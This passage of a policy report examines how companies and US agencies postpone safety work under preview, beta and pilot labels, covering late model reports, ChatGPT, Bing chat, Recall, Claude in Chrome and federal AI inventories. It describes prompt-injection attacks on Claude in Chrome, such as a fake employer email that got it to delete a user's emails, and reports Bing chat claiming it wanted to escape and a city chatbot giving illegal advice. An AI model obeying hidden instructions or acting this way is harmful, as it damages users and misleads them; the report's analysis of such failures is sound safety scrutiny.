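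- **OpenAI** published reports on the day it launched its previews of o1 and GPT-4.5. Its late report and its refusal to write one concerned Deep Research and GPT-4.1, which had no such label.
- **xAI** called Grok 3 a beta and launched Grok 4 as a finished product. Outsiders looked for safety reports on both some weeks or months after launch and found none.
- **Google** published no card for one experimental model and a late card for the next, but published cards for Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro on launch day even though both were previews.

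Google's safety reports for preview models were late in early 2025 but punctual from November. Google kept using preview labels throughout, so the label alone cannot explain the change. In the meantime, Google had faced public criticism and changed its safety framework to cover any external launch, and new laws had begun to require reports. Any of these could have caused the improvement, but their timing is not enough to tell which did.

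Yet the label probably did matter in early 2025, since Doshi gave it as the reason for the missing card. An explanation from the person in charge of the product is better evidence about that release than a count of 15. But the explanation could also be an excuse that Google came up with afterwards. If the card wasn't ready, Google might have released the model without one whatever label it used.

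Product immaturity and competitive pressure also make the comparison difficult, because each can lead to both a preview label and a late report. An immature product is more likely to be labeled a preview and to have unfinished safety tests. A company rushing to answer a competitor may launch before the report is finished, and call the model experimental because it has had little time to polish it. Preview labels and late reports would therefore tend to appear together even if the label had no effect on the delay.

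A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose companies rush 100 launches and prepare 100 others carefully. They label 80 of the rushed launches and 20 of the careful ones as previews. Reports are late for half of the rushed launches and a tenth of the careful ones, with or without the label.

| | Rushed and late | Careful and late | Share of reports that are late |
|---|---|---|---|
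| 100 launches with a label | 40 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 42% |
| 100 launches without a label | 10 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 18% |

In this hypothetical example, reports on labelled models are late more than twice as often, although the label doesn't cause the delay. Among rushed launches alone, 50% of reports are late whether or not the model is labelled. Making the same comparison with real releases would require knowing which ones the company rushed, and companies rarely disclose that. There were signs of haste at Google. Transformer cited a Wired report that several of the company's product reviewers had quit because they felt it had not fully dealt with their concerns about launches.

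Confounding can also hide a real effect of the preview label. Companies often use preview labels for their most advanced models, which attract the most attention and clearly fall within the voluntary commitments. They may release a lesser model, such as GPT-4.1, with neither a preview label nor a report. If so, reports for labelled models would seem punctual because the models are important, even if the label itself encouraged delay.

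*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI tests, asks developers to record when they ran each test and when each audience received the results. Developers would also have to disclose whether they had tested a different version from the one they released. Readers could then see whether a report was late because testing was late or because finished results waited for publication.

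The same proposal includes cryptographic commitments for material that a developer cannot publish yet. On launch day, a company could publish a hash of its test report, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file is altered. Once the company released the report, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the document had existed at launch. Google could have done this on 25 March 2025 with very little effort, which would have made its statement that testing came first much easier to check.

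But a hash would give users no information about the model's risks in the meantime. In their letter, the parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, and to publish its reports on a fixed timetable. The report would then be due on that day, even if Google called the release experimental. The definition would still leave out restricted releases such as Gemini 4 Argon, so for those a developer would have to promise the first outside users a report.

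## What happened to missing safeguards in four products launched as previews

A missing safeguard directly exposes people to harm until the company adds it, while a late safety report mostly deprives them of information. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chat and Recall, and Anthropic's browser extension all lacked important safeguards when the companies launched or announced them as previews. The main pressure to add those safeguards came from a different source for each product.

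### ChatGPT's privacy notices and age checks

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with no check on users' ages. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, later concluded that OpenAI had also failed to tell people properly how it used their data and had no adequate legal basis for training its models on that data. These duties under the GDPR applied from launch, even though OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview.

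On 20 March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, 120 days after the launch, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to Italian users. WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) lists the lack of a system to keep minors out among the regulator's concerns.

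In April the regulator offered to lift the ban if OpenAI met a list of demands by the end of the month. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) lists demands on transparency, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for training. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had added information about its training data, a form for people in the EU to object to the use of their data for training, and a tool to verify ages at sign-up. Italian users shared screenshots that seemed to show a button for confirming one's age, which a child could click.

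The ban led OpenAI to add safeguards within 29 days that it had not added in the previous four months. But the age check was weak, and the Garante kept investigating. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine, having found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not report the March 2023 breach. According to Xinhua's *Italian regulator fines OpenAI 15 mln euros for personal data abuses* (2024), the Garante also concluded that weak age checks could have exposed children under 13 to inappropriate answers. The Garante had told OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May 2023, and found that it had not done so. It now ordered a six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet.

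A court in Rome suspended the fine and the campaign in March 2025 and annulled both a year later. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, the case depended on which country's regulator had the power to decide it. Under the GDPR, a company answers mostly to the regulator of the EU country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no European office when it launched ChatGPT, so any national regulator could act. It set up an Irish company four days after the data breach, and Ireland's regulator recognised that company as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The Garante adopted its final decision in November 2024, and the court held that by then the case belonged to Ireland's regulator.

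The court's full reasoning, published in May, shows that the judge did not rule on whether OpenAI had a legal basis for its training, told people enough about it or checked ages properly. The Irish regulator could take up those questions. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the judgment, was therefore wrong to describe it as overturning the substance of the Garante's decision. Canadian regulators found in May 2026 that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent from the start, but they applied Canadian law.

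Stronger age checks came much later than the button. In January 2026, more than three years after the launch, OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it would estimate which accounts probably belong to people under 18 and give them extra protection. *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026) reported that the rollout would reach the EU within weeks, and that OpenAI had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. The Italian regulator may therefore not have been the main reason for the worldwide change.

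Italian users now have to prove their age as well. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, an outside company, Persona, checks a live selfie, an official identity document or both, and users who miss the deadline may lose access. *Account disabled*, an undated post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an email from the company that set the deadline at 60 days after sign-up. If that is still the rule, a child could use ChatGPT for two months before anyone checks their age, although age prediction might flag the account sooner.

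ChatGPT's missing safeguards had different outcomes. OpenAI provided the required privacy information and objection form late, about five months after launch. It introduced a weaker version of the required age check in April 2023 and has since met the requirement in Italy, though late. The legal basis for training is still unresolved. The information campaign comes closest to having been dropped, if the Garante was right that OpenAI never carried it out properly.

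### Bing chat's limit on long conversations

Microsoft moved much faster with Bing chat, a chatbot inside its search engine that ran partly on GPT-4, according to Microsoft (2023). The company opened a limited preview on 7 February 2023. Within days, users found that the chatbot became erratic in long conversations. Fortune (2023) described the best-known case, in which the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose received messages saying that the chatbot was really called Sydney, wanted to escape the search engine and was in love with him.

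Microsoft then limited each conversation to five exchanges between the user and the chatbot. *Despite strange A.I. behavior and major fixes* (Associated Press, 2023) reported that by 22 February Microsoft was already bringing Bing chat to phones. In about two weeks, the company had launched the product, seen it fail in public, changed it and started widening access.

Microsoft could add the limit quickly because it didn't have to change the model, only end each conversation before the model was likely to go wrong. This was a sensible emergency measure, but it also stopped people from having long conversations for good reasons, and it didn't fix whatever made the model unstable. The outcome in February 2023 is best described as "met in weaker form". Microsoft renamed the product Copilot that November.

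Microsoft could have learned about the problem before the February launch. It had tested the chatbot on users in India, and some of them had run into similar behaviour the previous November, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature based on earlier models in India in late 2020 and had used the results in its work on the new Bing. Evidently it had not used them to limit conversations, so the pilot revealed the problem without protecting users at the next launch.

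The Indian test may also have skipped a safety review. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, which Microsoft (2023) said reviewed models above certain capability thresholds before their first release. But a *New Yorker* investigation, as summarised by the Indian news outlet Madhyamam, found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board of directors, reportedly heard about this informally after a meeting in which the chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned it.

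Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 and later confirmed that they had. The review counts as "met late" if the safety board reviewed the model afterwards and as "dropped" if it never did. Either way, Indian users had the model before the board approved it. The case also shows a weakness in internal review. The board could review only what the companies brought to it, so a team that considered its test too small or too early to count as a release could go ahead without asking.

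### Recall, rebuilt before its release

Recall is a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots of what a person is doing and stores them on the computer, so they can later search for something they saw. Microsoft planned to release it as a preview on 18 June 2024, on a new range of computers called Copilot+ PCs. Wynne (2024), in *Microsoft recalls Recall*, complained that it saved the screenshots to a database in clear text, so anyone who got into the files could read them. This was a post on a personal blog, but Microsoft's decision to encrypt the database supports the complaint.

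Recall drew criticism before its launch, and on 7 June Microsoft announced a first set of changes (listed in kurtsh, 2024). It then dropped the broad release and moved Recall to its Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft said it wanted to draw on their expertise before offering the feature to all owners of Copilot+ PCs.

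By the time Insiders received Recall, Microsoft had made these changes:

- Recall stays off unless the user turns it on.
- Users must enrol in Windows Hello, Microsoft's sign-in system, and prove that they are present before they can view any screenshots.
- Windows decrypts the screenshots only when the user signs in.
- Windows also encrypts the index that Recall uses for searches.
- Users must set up at least one biometric way to sign in, such as a fingerprint, as Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers* reported.

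The work took longer than Microsoft expected. The company first promised Recall to Insiders "in the coming weeks". It later promised it for October, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms Windows Recall for Copilot+ PCs is still coming*. The first Insiders got it on 22 November, 157 days after the planned launch. Microsoft extended the preview to computers with AMD and Intel chips on 6 December, according to its *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). It released Recall more widely in April 2025.

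None of the five changes required feedback from real users. Engineers know without a trial that they should encrypt a searchable record of someone's bank statements and private messages, and switching a feature off by default is easy. Recall also failed the test of reversibility, since nobody can take back screenshots once a thief has copied them. Microsoft could reasonably have released a preview with rough search results, but it had no good reason to leave the storage insecure.

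Recall is hard to fit into the six outcomes because they all apply to products that people have started using. Microsoft met its obligation late if the clock starts at the announced launch date. But these five safeguards were already in place when the first Insiders got Recall, so by that measure Microsoft had not postponed them at all. The second measure describes the harm better because the public never had the insecure version, although Microsoft lost five months and some of its reputation.

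The changes mainly protect the computer's owner. If someone sends a private message to a friend who has turned Recall on, Recall may capture the message in a screenshot. Switching the feature off by default makes this less common, but the sender still can't refuse.

### How Anthropic widened access to its browser extension

Anthropic launched its browser extension, Claude in Chrome, knowing that the agent could not reliably resist hidden instructions in web pages and emails, and published a measurement of this weakness the same day. In one of Anthropic's tests, an email disguised as a message from an employer got Claude to delete the user's emails without asking.

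The programmer Simon Willison called the 11.2% success rate of such attacks at the start of the pilot "still a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that anyone should release this kind of agent without completely reliable protection. On a separate set of four attack types that exist only in browsers, such as instructions in form fields that people cannot see, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. But Anthropic had developed some of those safeguards specifically for these attacks, so the result is little evidence of how well they would stop attacks that nobody had yet thought of.

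Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025) also made wider release conditional on studying more kinds of attack and learning how to get the success rates "much closer to zero". The dates below come mostly from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025). "Max" is one of Anthropic's more expensive subscriptions.

| Date | Who had access | New success rate for attacks, with safeguards on |
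|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2% |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None announced |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone else on the Max waiting list | None announced |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, in beta | 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model |
| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, in beta | None announced |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, general availability | 0% to 0.3% in a harder test |

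Anthropic increased the number of users tenfold after three weeks. Its notes on the two September expansions list new features, including longer tasks and work across several tabs, but no new safeguards. The company had said it would expand access "as we develop stronger safety measures". It may have added some without mentioning them, but outsiders had no evidence that the success rate had fallen by the time thousands more people were using the extension.

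The evidence came in November, when Anthropic compared the original safeguards with improved ones. The test used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment.

| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards from August | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
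| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Most of the gain came from the improved safeguards, which cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%. Switching to the much more resistant Opus 4.5 with the original safeguards would have cut it only to 7.6%. The original safeguards had surprisingly little effect in this test, and almost none for Haiku 4.5, which had been the extension's default model since October.

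Anthropic gave the November results as one reason for moving the extension from research preview to beta, and warned that even a 1% attack success rate was a meaningful risk. A later, harder test suggests the risk was larger than it looked. In that test, attacks supplied by professional red-teamers succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards from November 2025. The two tests differ in their grading and in how much the model reasoned, which may explain part of the gap between 1.4% and 16.7%. But the extension had apparently met the condition of getting "much closer to zero" only for the attacks Anthropic was using at the time. Such a condition should specify who chooses the attacks and require new ones before each expansion.

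By general availability, almost no attacks in the harder test succeeded against the latest models with every safeguard on. Anthropic checked the few successful ones by hand and judged them all low severity. Because attacks had become less likely to succeed, Anthropic gave the agent more freedom. A classifier (a program that sorts safe actions from unsafe ones) now checks Claude's actions, so the user no longer has to approve each one. The pilot blocked financial sites, but according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude now asks for permission before opening them. A successful attack is much less likely than in 2025 but could do more damage.

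In the same guide, Anthropic still describes the extension as "in beta in the Chrome browser", although it has announced general availability. Anthropic's beta terms set a low limit on liability, so the difference matters to anyone who suffers a loss.

Anthropic's condition covered only the danger it had chosen to measure, and attackers can also take over the agent without hidden instructions. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* (2026) reported that the security firm LayerX found in April that other browser extensions could send commands to Claude, and that LayerX considered Anthropic's May fix only partial. Three weeks after general availability, another firm demonstrated a related weakness in five companies' products, including Anthropic's, though it knew of no real attacks, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026).

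The defences against hidden instructions fit "met late". Anthropic had said it needed to fix vulnerabilities before general availability, and a year later it had much stronger evidence that it had fixed them. It never said what result would be good enough, so someone who thinks 0.3% is too high could reasonably choose "met in weaker form".

### What pushed the companies to act

| Product and missing safeguard | Main push | How long it took | Outcome |
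|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: privacy information and objection form | Regulator | 149 days after launch | Met late |
| ChatGPT: age checks | Regulator, and perhaps lawsuits | 149 days for a weak check, years for stronger ones | Met in weaker form, then late in Italy |
| ChatGPT: legal basis for training | Regulator | No ruling on the substance in Italy | Still open |
| Bing chat: protection in long conversations | Public failure | About two weeks | Met in weaker form |
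| Recall: secure storage and sign-in | Outside critics | 157 days after the planned launch | Met late, but before public use |
| Claude in Chrome: defences against hidden instructions | The company's own condition | 90 days for a large improvement, a year to general availability | Met late |

Public embarrassment produced the fastest but narrowest change. Microsoft had to stop Bing chat from generating more alarming headlines, and it did so by limiting conversations to five turns. Pressure from the press also depends on the failure being easy to see, and a missing legal basis is much less visible than a chatbot declaring its love to a journalist.

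During both the Italian ban and the withdrawal of Recall, people could not use the product until the company had done the safety work, and that probably mattered more than who applied the pressure. OpenAI met the conditions for reopening in Italy before the deadline. But once the service was running again, the Garante had to rely on a fine, which it took another 19 months to announce and which a court then annulled. The US drug regulator had similar trouble with overdue confirmatory trials.

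The condition Anthropic set for itself led to the best-documented improvement of the four products. The company measured the problem before launch, published the unflattering results and measured again, so outsiders can see roughly how much safer the extension became. It did this without waiting for a child to be harmed or a columnist to raise the alarm. But Anthropic alone judged whether it had met the condition, and it gave nine thousand more people access before publishing any evidence of progress.

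Outside researchers found problems with Recall and the browser extension that the companies had either missed or decided to accept. Researchers can do this only if they have access to the product and are free to publish, and the secrecy clauses in some preview terms can stop them from publishing.

These explanations rest mostly on the order of events. A company under pressure from a regulator may also be worried about lawsuits, and Anthropic had a commercial reason to fix its extension, since few businesses will give an unsafe agent access to their email. There is also no way to know when OpenAI would have added a privacy form if the Garante had not intervened in 2023.

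Four chosen cases also cannot show how often companies finish postponed safety work. People know about these products because someone noticed the missing safeguard and made it public, which tends to get the work done. A small company that quietly left a safeguard out of a beta would probably never appear in such a list. Even a random sample of four would show little. If all four companies had finished their postponed work, the true share that do so could still be as low as 47%, because at that rate there would be about a 5% chance (0.47⁴) of drawing four successes.

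## The exemption for pilots in US federal agencies

US federal agencies must publish a list of their AI uses, including pilots, every year, so the record covers many systems that no journalist has written about. Since April 2025, a rule has let agencies start a pilot before doing most of the safety work required at full deployment.

The rule is part of memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which Russell Vought, director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent to agencies on 3 April 2025. It binds only federal agencies, so it does not cover local projects such as New York City's chatbot.

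### Seven practices and four conditions

The memo's strictest requirements apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memo presumes that some uses qualify, including detecting benefit fraud, screening job applicants and tracking private vehicles over time. An official can overturn the presumption for a particular system by explaining in writing why it does not fit the definition. If a system is high-impact, the agency must:

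1. test it before deployment and plan how to reduce its risks;
2. complete an impact assessment, which includes comments from a reviewer who did not help develop the system and the signature of the official who accepts the risk;
3. monitor it for poor performance and harmful effects;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, when practicable, a fail-safe;
6. give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
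7. let users and the public submit feedback, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices. After that, they had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply.

Pilots are exempt from all seven practices if they meet four conditions:

- The pilot is "of limited scale and duration".
- The agency's chief AI officer has certified that it may go ahead, and the agency tracks the certification centrally.
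- When possible, people who may interact with the AI can opt in and out, with enough notice to make an informed choice.
- The agency applies the minimum practices "where practicable".

The memo sets no maximum length or size for a pilot. "Limited" could mean three months in one office or three years in ten states, whereas real-world tests under the EU's AI Act can last a year at most. The last two conditions also don't apply if an agency decides that meeting them is impossible or impracticable. The main check is therefore the certification, but the memo does not specify what the officer has to examine before signing.

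An agency that wants to skip a practice in a deployed system needs a waiver. The chief AI officer must assess the risks of that system, explain the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary. Vought required none of this for a pilot certification, even though a waiver may cover only one practice and the pilot exemption covers all seven. An agency that wants to postpone as many practices as it can with the least paperwork therefore has a reason to call its system a pilot.

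### What the previous memo allowed

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, March 2024), which had no such exemption. The earlier memo excused agencies from its minimum practices only while they were evaluating a product they might buy or testing a system in order to meet the requirements. A footnote barred them from applying the testing exclusion to AI used "in real-world conditions", except where the section specifically allowed it.

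The 2024 memo encouraged pilots as the last stage of testing, "with strong monitoring, evaluation, and safeguards in place". This sentence arguably gave specific permission for real-world pilots, but only with safeguards. Agencies that needed more time could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year, and had to submit a plan for finishing the work. M-25-21 doesn't require an end date or a plan for a pilot.

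The older memo had weaknesses too. It allowed waivers. Some commenters wanted OMB to penalize agencies that did not comply, for instance through their budgets, but OMB declined to commit to this in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). OMB also moved the compliance deadline from August to December 2024 after many commenters called the original date too early.

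### The 2025 inventory

In the inventory for 2025, 41 agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 were high-impact. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to take part. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's data, gives these totals by stage:

| Stage | Uses | Share of uses with a known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 45% |
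| Pilot | 440 | 13% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 32% |
| Retired | 314 | 10% |

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of AI uses with a known stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. Most of these were in pre-deployment, where a system should not yet affect anyone, and 440 were pilots. Most federal uses are not high-impact, so probably far fewer than 440 needed the exemption.

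The stages that agencies report are not always reliable. In January 2026 the immigration agency ICE listed a translation tool as in pre-deployment, but later gave its start date as June 2025. The Coast Guard listed a system for spotting people in distress in the water as a pilot, although it had been operational since September 2024.

Brookings also found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about risk. Agencies began publishing these entries in January, before the practices were due, and a blank field does not prove that an agency skipped the work. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses and did not add fields for the practices until April, so it probably accounts for many of the blanks.

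The entries on appeals are still worrying, because the register lists only 16 high-impact uses with an established appeals process. Another 78 had one in progress, 34 were marked as not applicable and 317 had no entry. Some of these systems were not yet in use, so nobody needed to appeal.

### Losing the high-impact label

An agency doesn't need the pilot exemption if it decides that its system is not high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of those that agencies had flagged in 2024 as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept a higher-risk label and 32 lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used in law enforcement. Another eight uses gained a higher-risk label in 2025.

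In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the system's output was not the "principal basis" for a decision. In the 2025 inventory, agencies determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings fellow, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

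ICE's targeting tool ELITE shows why the "principal basis" test is hard to apply. The tool extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers check them before deciding what to do. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE, decided that ELITE was not high-impact. An officer makes the final decision, but might never have gone to an address without the tool. Under Vought's memo, AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so an officer's review alone should not determine whether ELITE is high-impact.

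Hiring may be the next area to lose the high-impact label. The memo presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. But in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026).

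### Why outsiders lose track of pilots

To find out whether agencies finish postponed work, a researcher would take the pilots from one year's inventory, find the same systems a year or two later and check their safeguards. This requires an identifier that stays the same when a system's name changes. Some agencies don't provide one, and OMB left identifiers out of the combined lists for 2023 and 2024.

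Suppose an agency reports "Claims Triage Pilot" one year and "Benefits Review Assistant" the next. The pilot may have ended, or it may have gone into production under a new name. If a researcher assumes it ended, the count will miss the most important case, a pilot that became permanent without the postponed safeguards.

According to Brookings, agencies flagged 351 uses as affecting rights or safety in 2024, of which 175 kept a higher-risk label in 2025 and 32 lost it. The other 144, or 41%, apparently had no match by name that year. Agencies may have stopped using some of them, but nobody can tell how many from the names alone.

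### The deadline of 3 April 2026

When the 365 days ended, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table summarises some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported all practices in place for its one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguard fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them |
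| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact pilot; gave no information on appeals for its two other high-impact uses |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; had not met all requirements for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact |
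| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Had posted no updated inventory |

The deadline prompted some action. The VA filled in 90 entries, which suggests that even an agency with many medical systems can do the work, although nobody outside the department has confirmed what it reported. Energy's change may also have been proper, since a general office assistant is rarely a principal basis for decisions about people's rights. But Energy didn't respond to FedScoop's questions, so its reasons are unclear.

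Agencies rarely used waivers. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which waived independent review of a document-search tool although it did not consider the tool high-impact. Moving a system to another stage or category had the same practical effect as a waiver and required less explanation.

### ICE's licence-plate tool

DHS posted its update in July, more than three months late. By then, ICE had changed its entry for "License Plate Capture and Analysis", as FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes:

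| Date | Stage | Safeguard fields |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Operational, according to DHS | No inventory entry for this date |
| January 2026 | In use | All "in-progress" |
| 3 April 2026 | Deadline to comply or stop | No update from DHS |
| July 2026 | Pilot | All removed |

ICE gave no reason for moving the tool back to a pilot, and DHS did not respond to FedScoop before publication. The inventory doesn't show whether ICE stopped using the tool in April, reduced its use or kept using it as before.

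ICE may have had a good reason, such as restricting the tool to a few offices while it finished the safeguards, or correcting a mistake in the January entry. But the exemption covers pilots of a "proposed" use, and it is hard to call a tool proposed when it had been operational for about seven months by the deadline.

The other conditions are no easier to check. FedScoop's account gives no limit on the pilot's size or duration. The chief AI officer may have certified it, but the memo doesn't require DHS to publish the certification. Drivers can't realistically opt out of having a camera read their plates, so the condition on choice doesn't protect them. ICE should still be applying whichever practices are practicable, such as training operators, but it left no entry showing which those are.

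On this evidence, "reclassified" best describes the outcome, because the change of stage removed the duty. If ICE is still working on the safeguards during the pilot, "still open" would be more accurate.

Mobile Fortify, another ICE tool, has a fuller record. Agents began using the app on 20 May 2025 to identify people from their faces and fingerprints. In January 2026 ICE had still not finished the impact assessment or the monitoring protocols, FedScoop reported. By June, according to EconoTimes, the app's entry listed sufficient monitoring as in place. The monitoring requirement therefore looks "met late", but the entry includes no results, and ICE says it does not test or evaluate the matching models, which another agency operates.

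An agency can also lower a system's classification after it has already done the safety work. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) downgraded an app that travellers use to confirm their identity, gave no reason, and deleted safeguard entries it had previously filled in.

### What auditors found

The Small Business Administration (SBA) paid the software company Palantir $300,000 in January 2026 for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reported in September that the SBA's inspector general found the pilot missing from the agency's inventory and believed it was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, although the model might flag people's loans as fraudulent.

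The memo lists fraud detection in government services among the uses it presumes to be high-impact, which supports the inspector general's view. The SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses, so it was poorly equipped to judge whether the system qualified, though the managers could reply that investigators, not the model, decide whom to pursue. In July, two months before the inspector general published these findings, the agency announced that it was expanding its work with Palantir. It has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to improve how it classifies systems.

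Other systems besides the SBA's pilot are missing from public inventories. EconoTimes reports that DHS's inspector general found 66 AI uses that the department had listed internally but left out of its public reporting without formal justification. According to Lawfare, records released through a lawsuit show that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, while the public inventory listed 23. Any count of pilots based on the public inventories is therefore probably too low.

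### Can agencies assess what they have never tried?

The case for the exemption is that agencies cannot assess a system properly until they have tried it. For the impact assessment, they have to estimate the system's benefits and compare them with their existing process, and before a trial those estimates are partly guesses. For a three-month test with 20 employees, preparing the full set of documents might cost more than the test. Federal technologists who had successfully expanded pilots told Brookings that explicit room to experiment was important in a cautious bureaucracy.

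This is a good reason to postpone precise measurements of accuracy and benefit, but not to postpone an appeals route, staff training or a way to switch the system off. An agency can arrange all of these without knowing how well the system works. The phrase "where practicable" seems to allow for this difference, but the agency that wants to start the pilot decides what is practicable.

The argument also depends on agencies learning from what they try. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense Department, DHS, the VA and the General Services Administration. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that none of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from such purchases, because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change. GAO studied purchasing, not pilots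 as such, but an exemption meant for learning is harder to justify for an agency that does not record what it learned.

Agencies were also trying many uses of AI before the exemption existed. They reported 710 uses in 2023 and roughly 2,100 in 2024. These figures weaken the argument that agencies would have tried little without a blanket exemption. They don't prove that strict rules have no effect on experiments, because better reporting explains some of the growth and agencies didn't have to follow the 2024 memo's practices until that December.

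Staff shortages could make a temporary exemption permanent. Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an Agriculture Department official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026 because of cuts. An agency that lacks the staff to supervise a system at full scale has a reason to keep calling it a pilot, and the memo sets no date by which the agency must stop doing so.

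OMB could close most of these gaps and still allow experiments by changing the certification. Each certification could include an end date, a maximum number of people affected, the practices that apply from the first day and those the agency is postponing. If agencies published each certification under a permanent identifier, then when the end date arrived, anyone could check whether the agency had finished the work, stopped the pilot or continued it with the work unfinished.

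## How city, police and welfare pilots ended

Inventories seldom record how a pilot ended, so the best evidence comes from a few cases that outsiders followed or agencies documented. New York closed a business chatbot after more than two years in beta. London's police began using facial recognition routinely after trials, and Amsterdam abandoned a model for screening welfare applications. The British government opened its own chatbot to the public after two pilots and published the results of both.

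### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York announced the chatbot in October 2023 as part of MyCity, a programme to put the city's services on one website. It ran on Microsoft's AI service, and the city wanted it to give business owners reliable answers from more than 2,000 official web pages. The City of New York's *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan for Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use in NYC* (2023) described the chatbot as still in beta and said the city would expand it in the coming months.

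In March 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY found that the chatbot was advising businesses to break the law. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, the chatbot told users that employers could take workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. Business owners who followed this advice might have been fined, and they would also have harmed workers and tenants who had never used the chatbot.

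The city kept the chatbot open. Within days it changed the page to describe the chatbot more prominently as "a beta product" and to tell users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. When reporters then asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and seemed to limit the kinds of questions the chatbot would handle.

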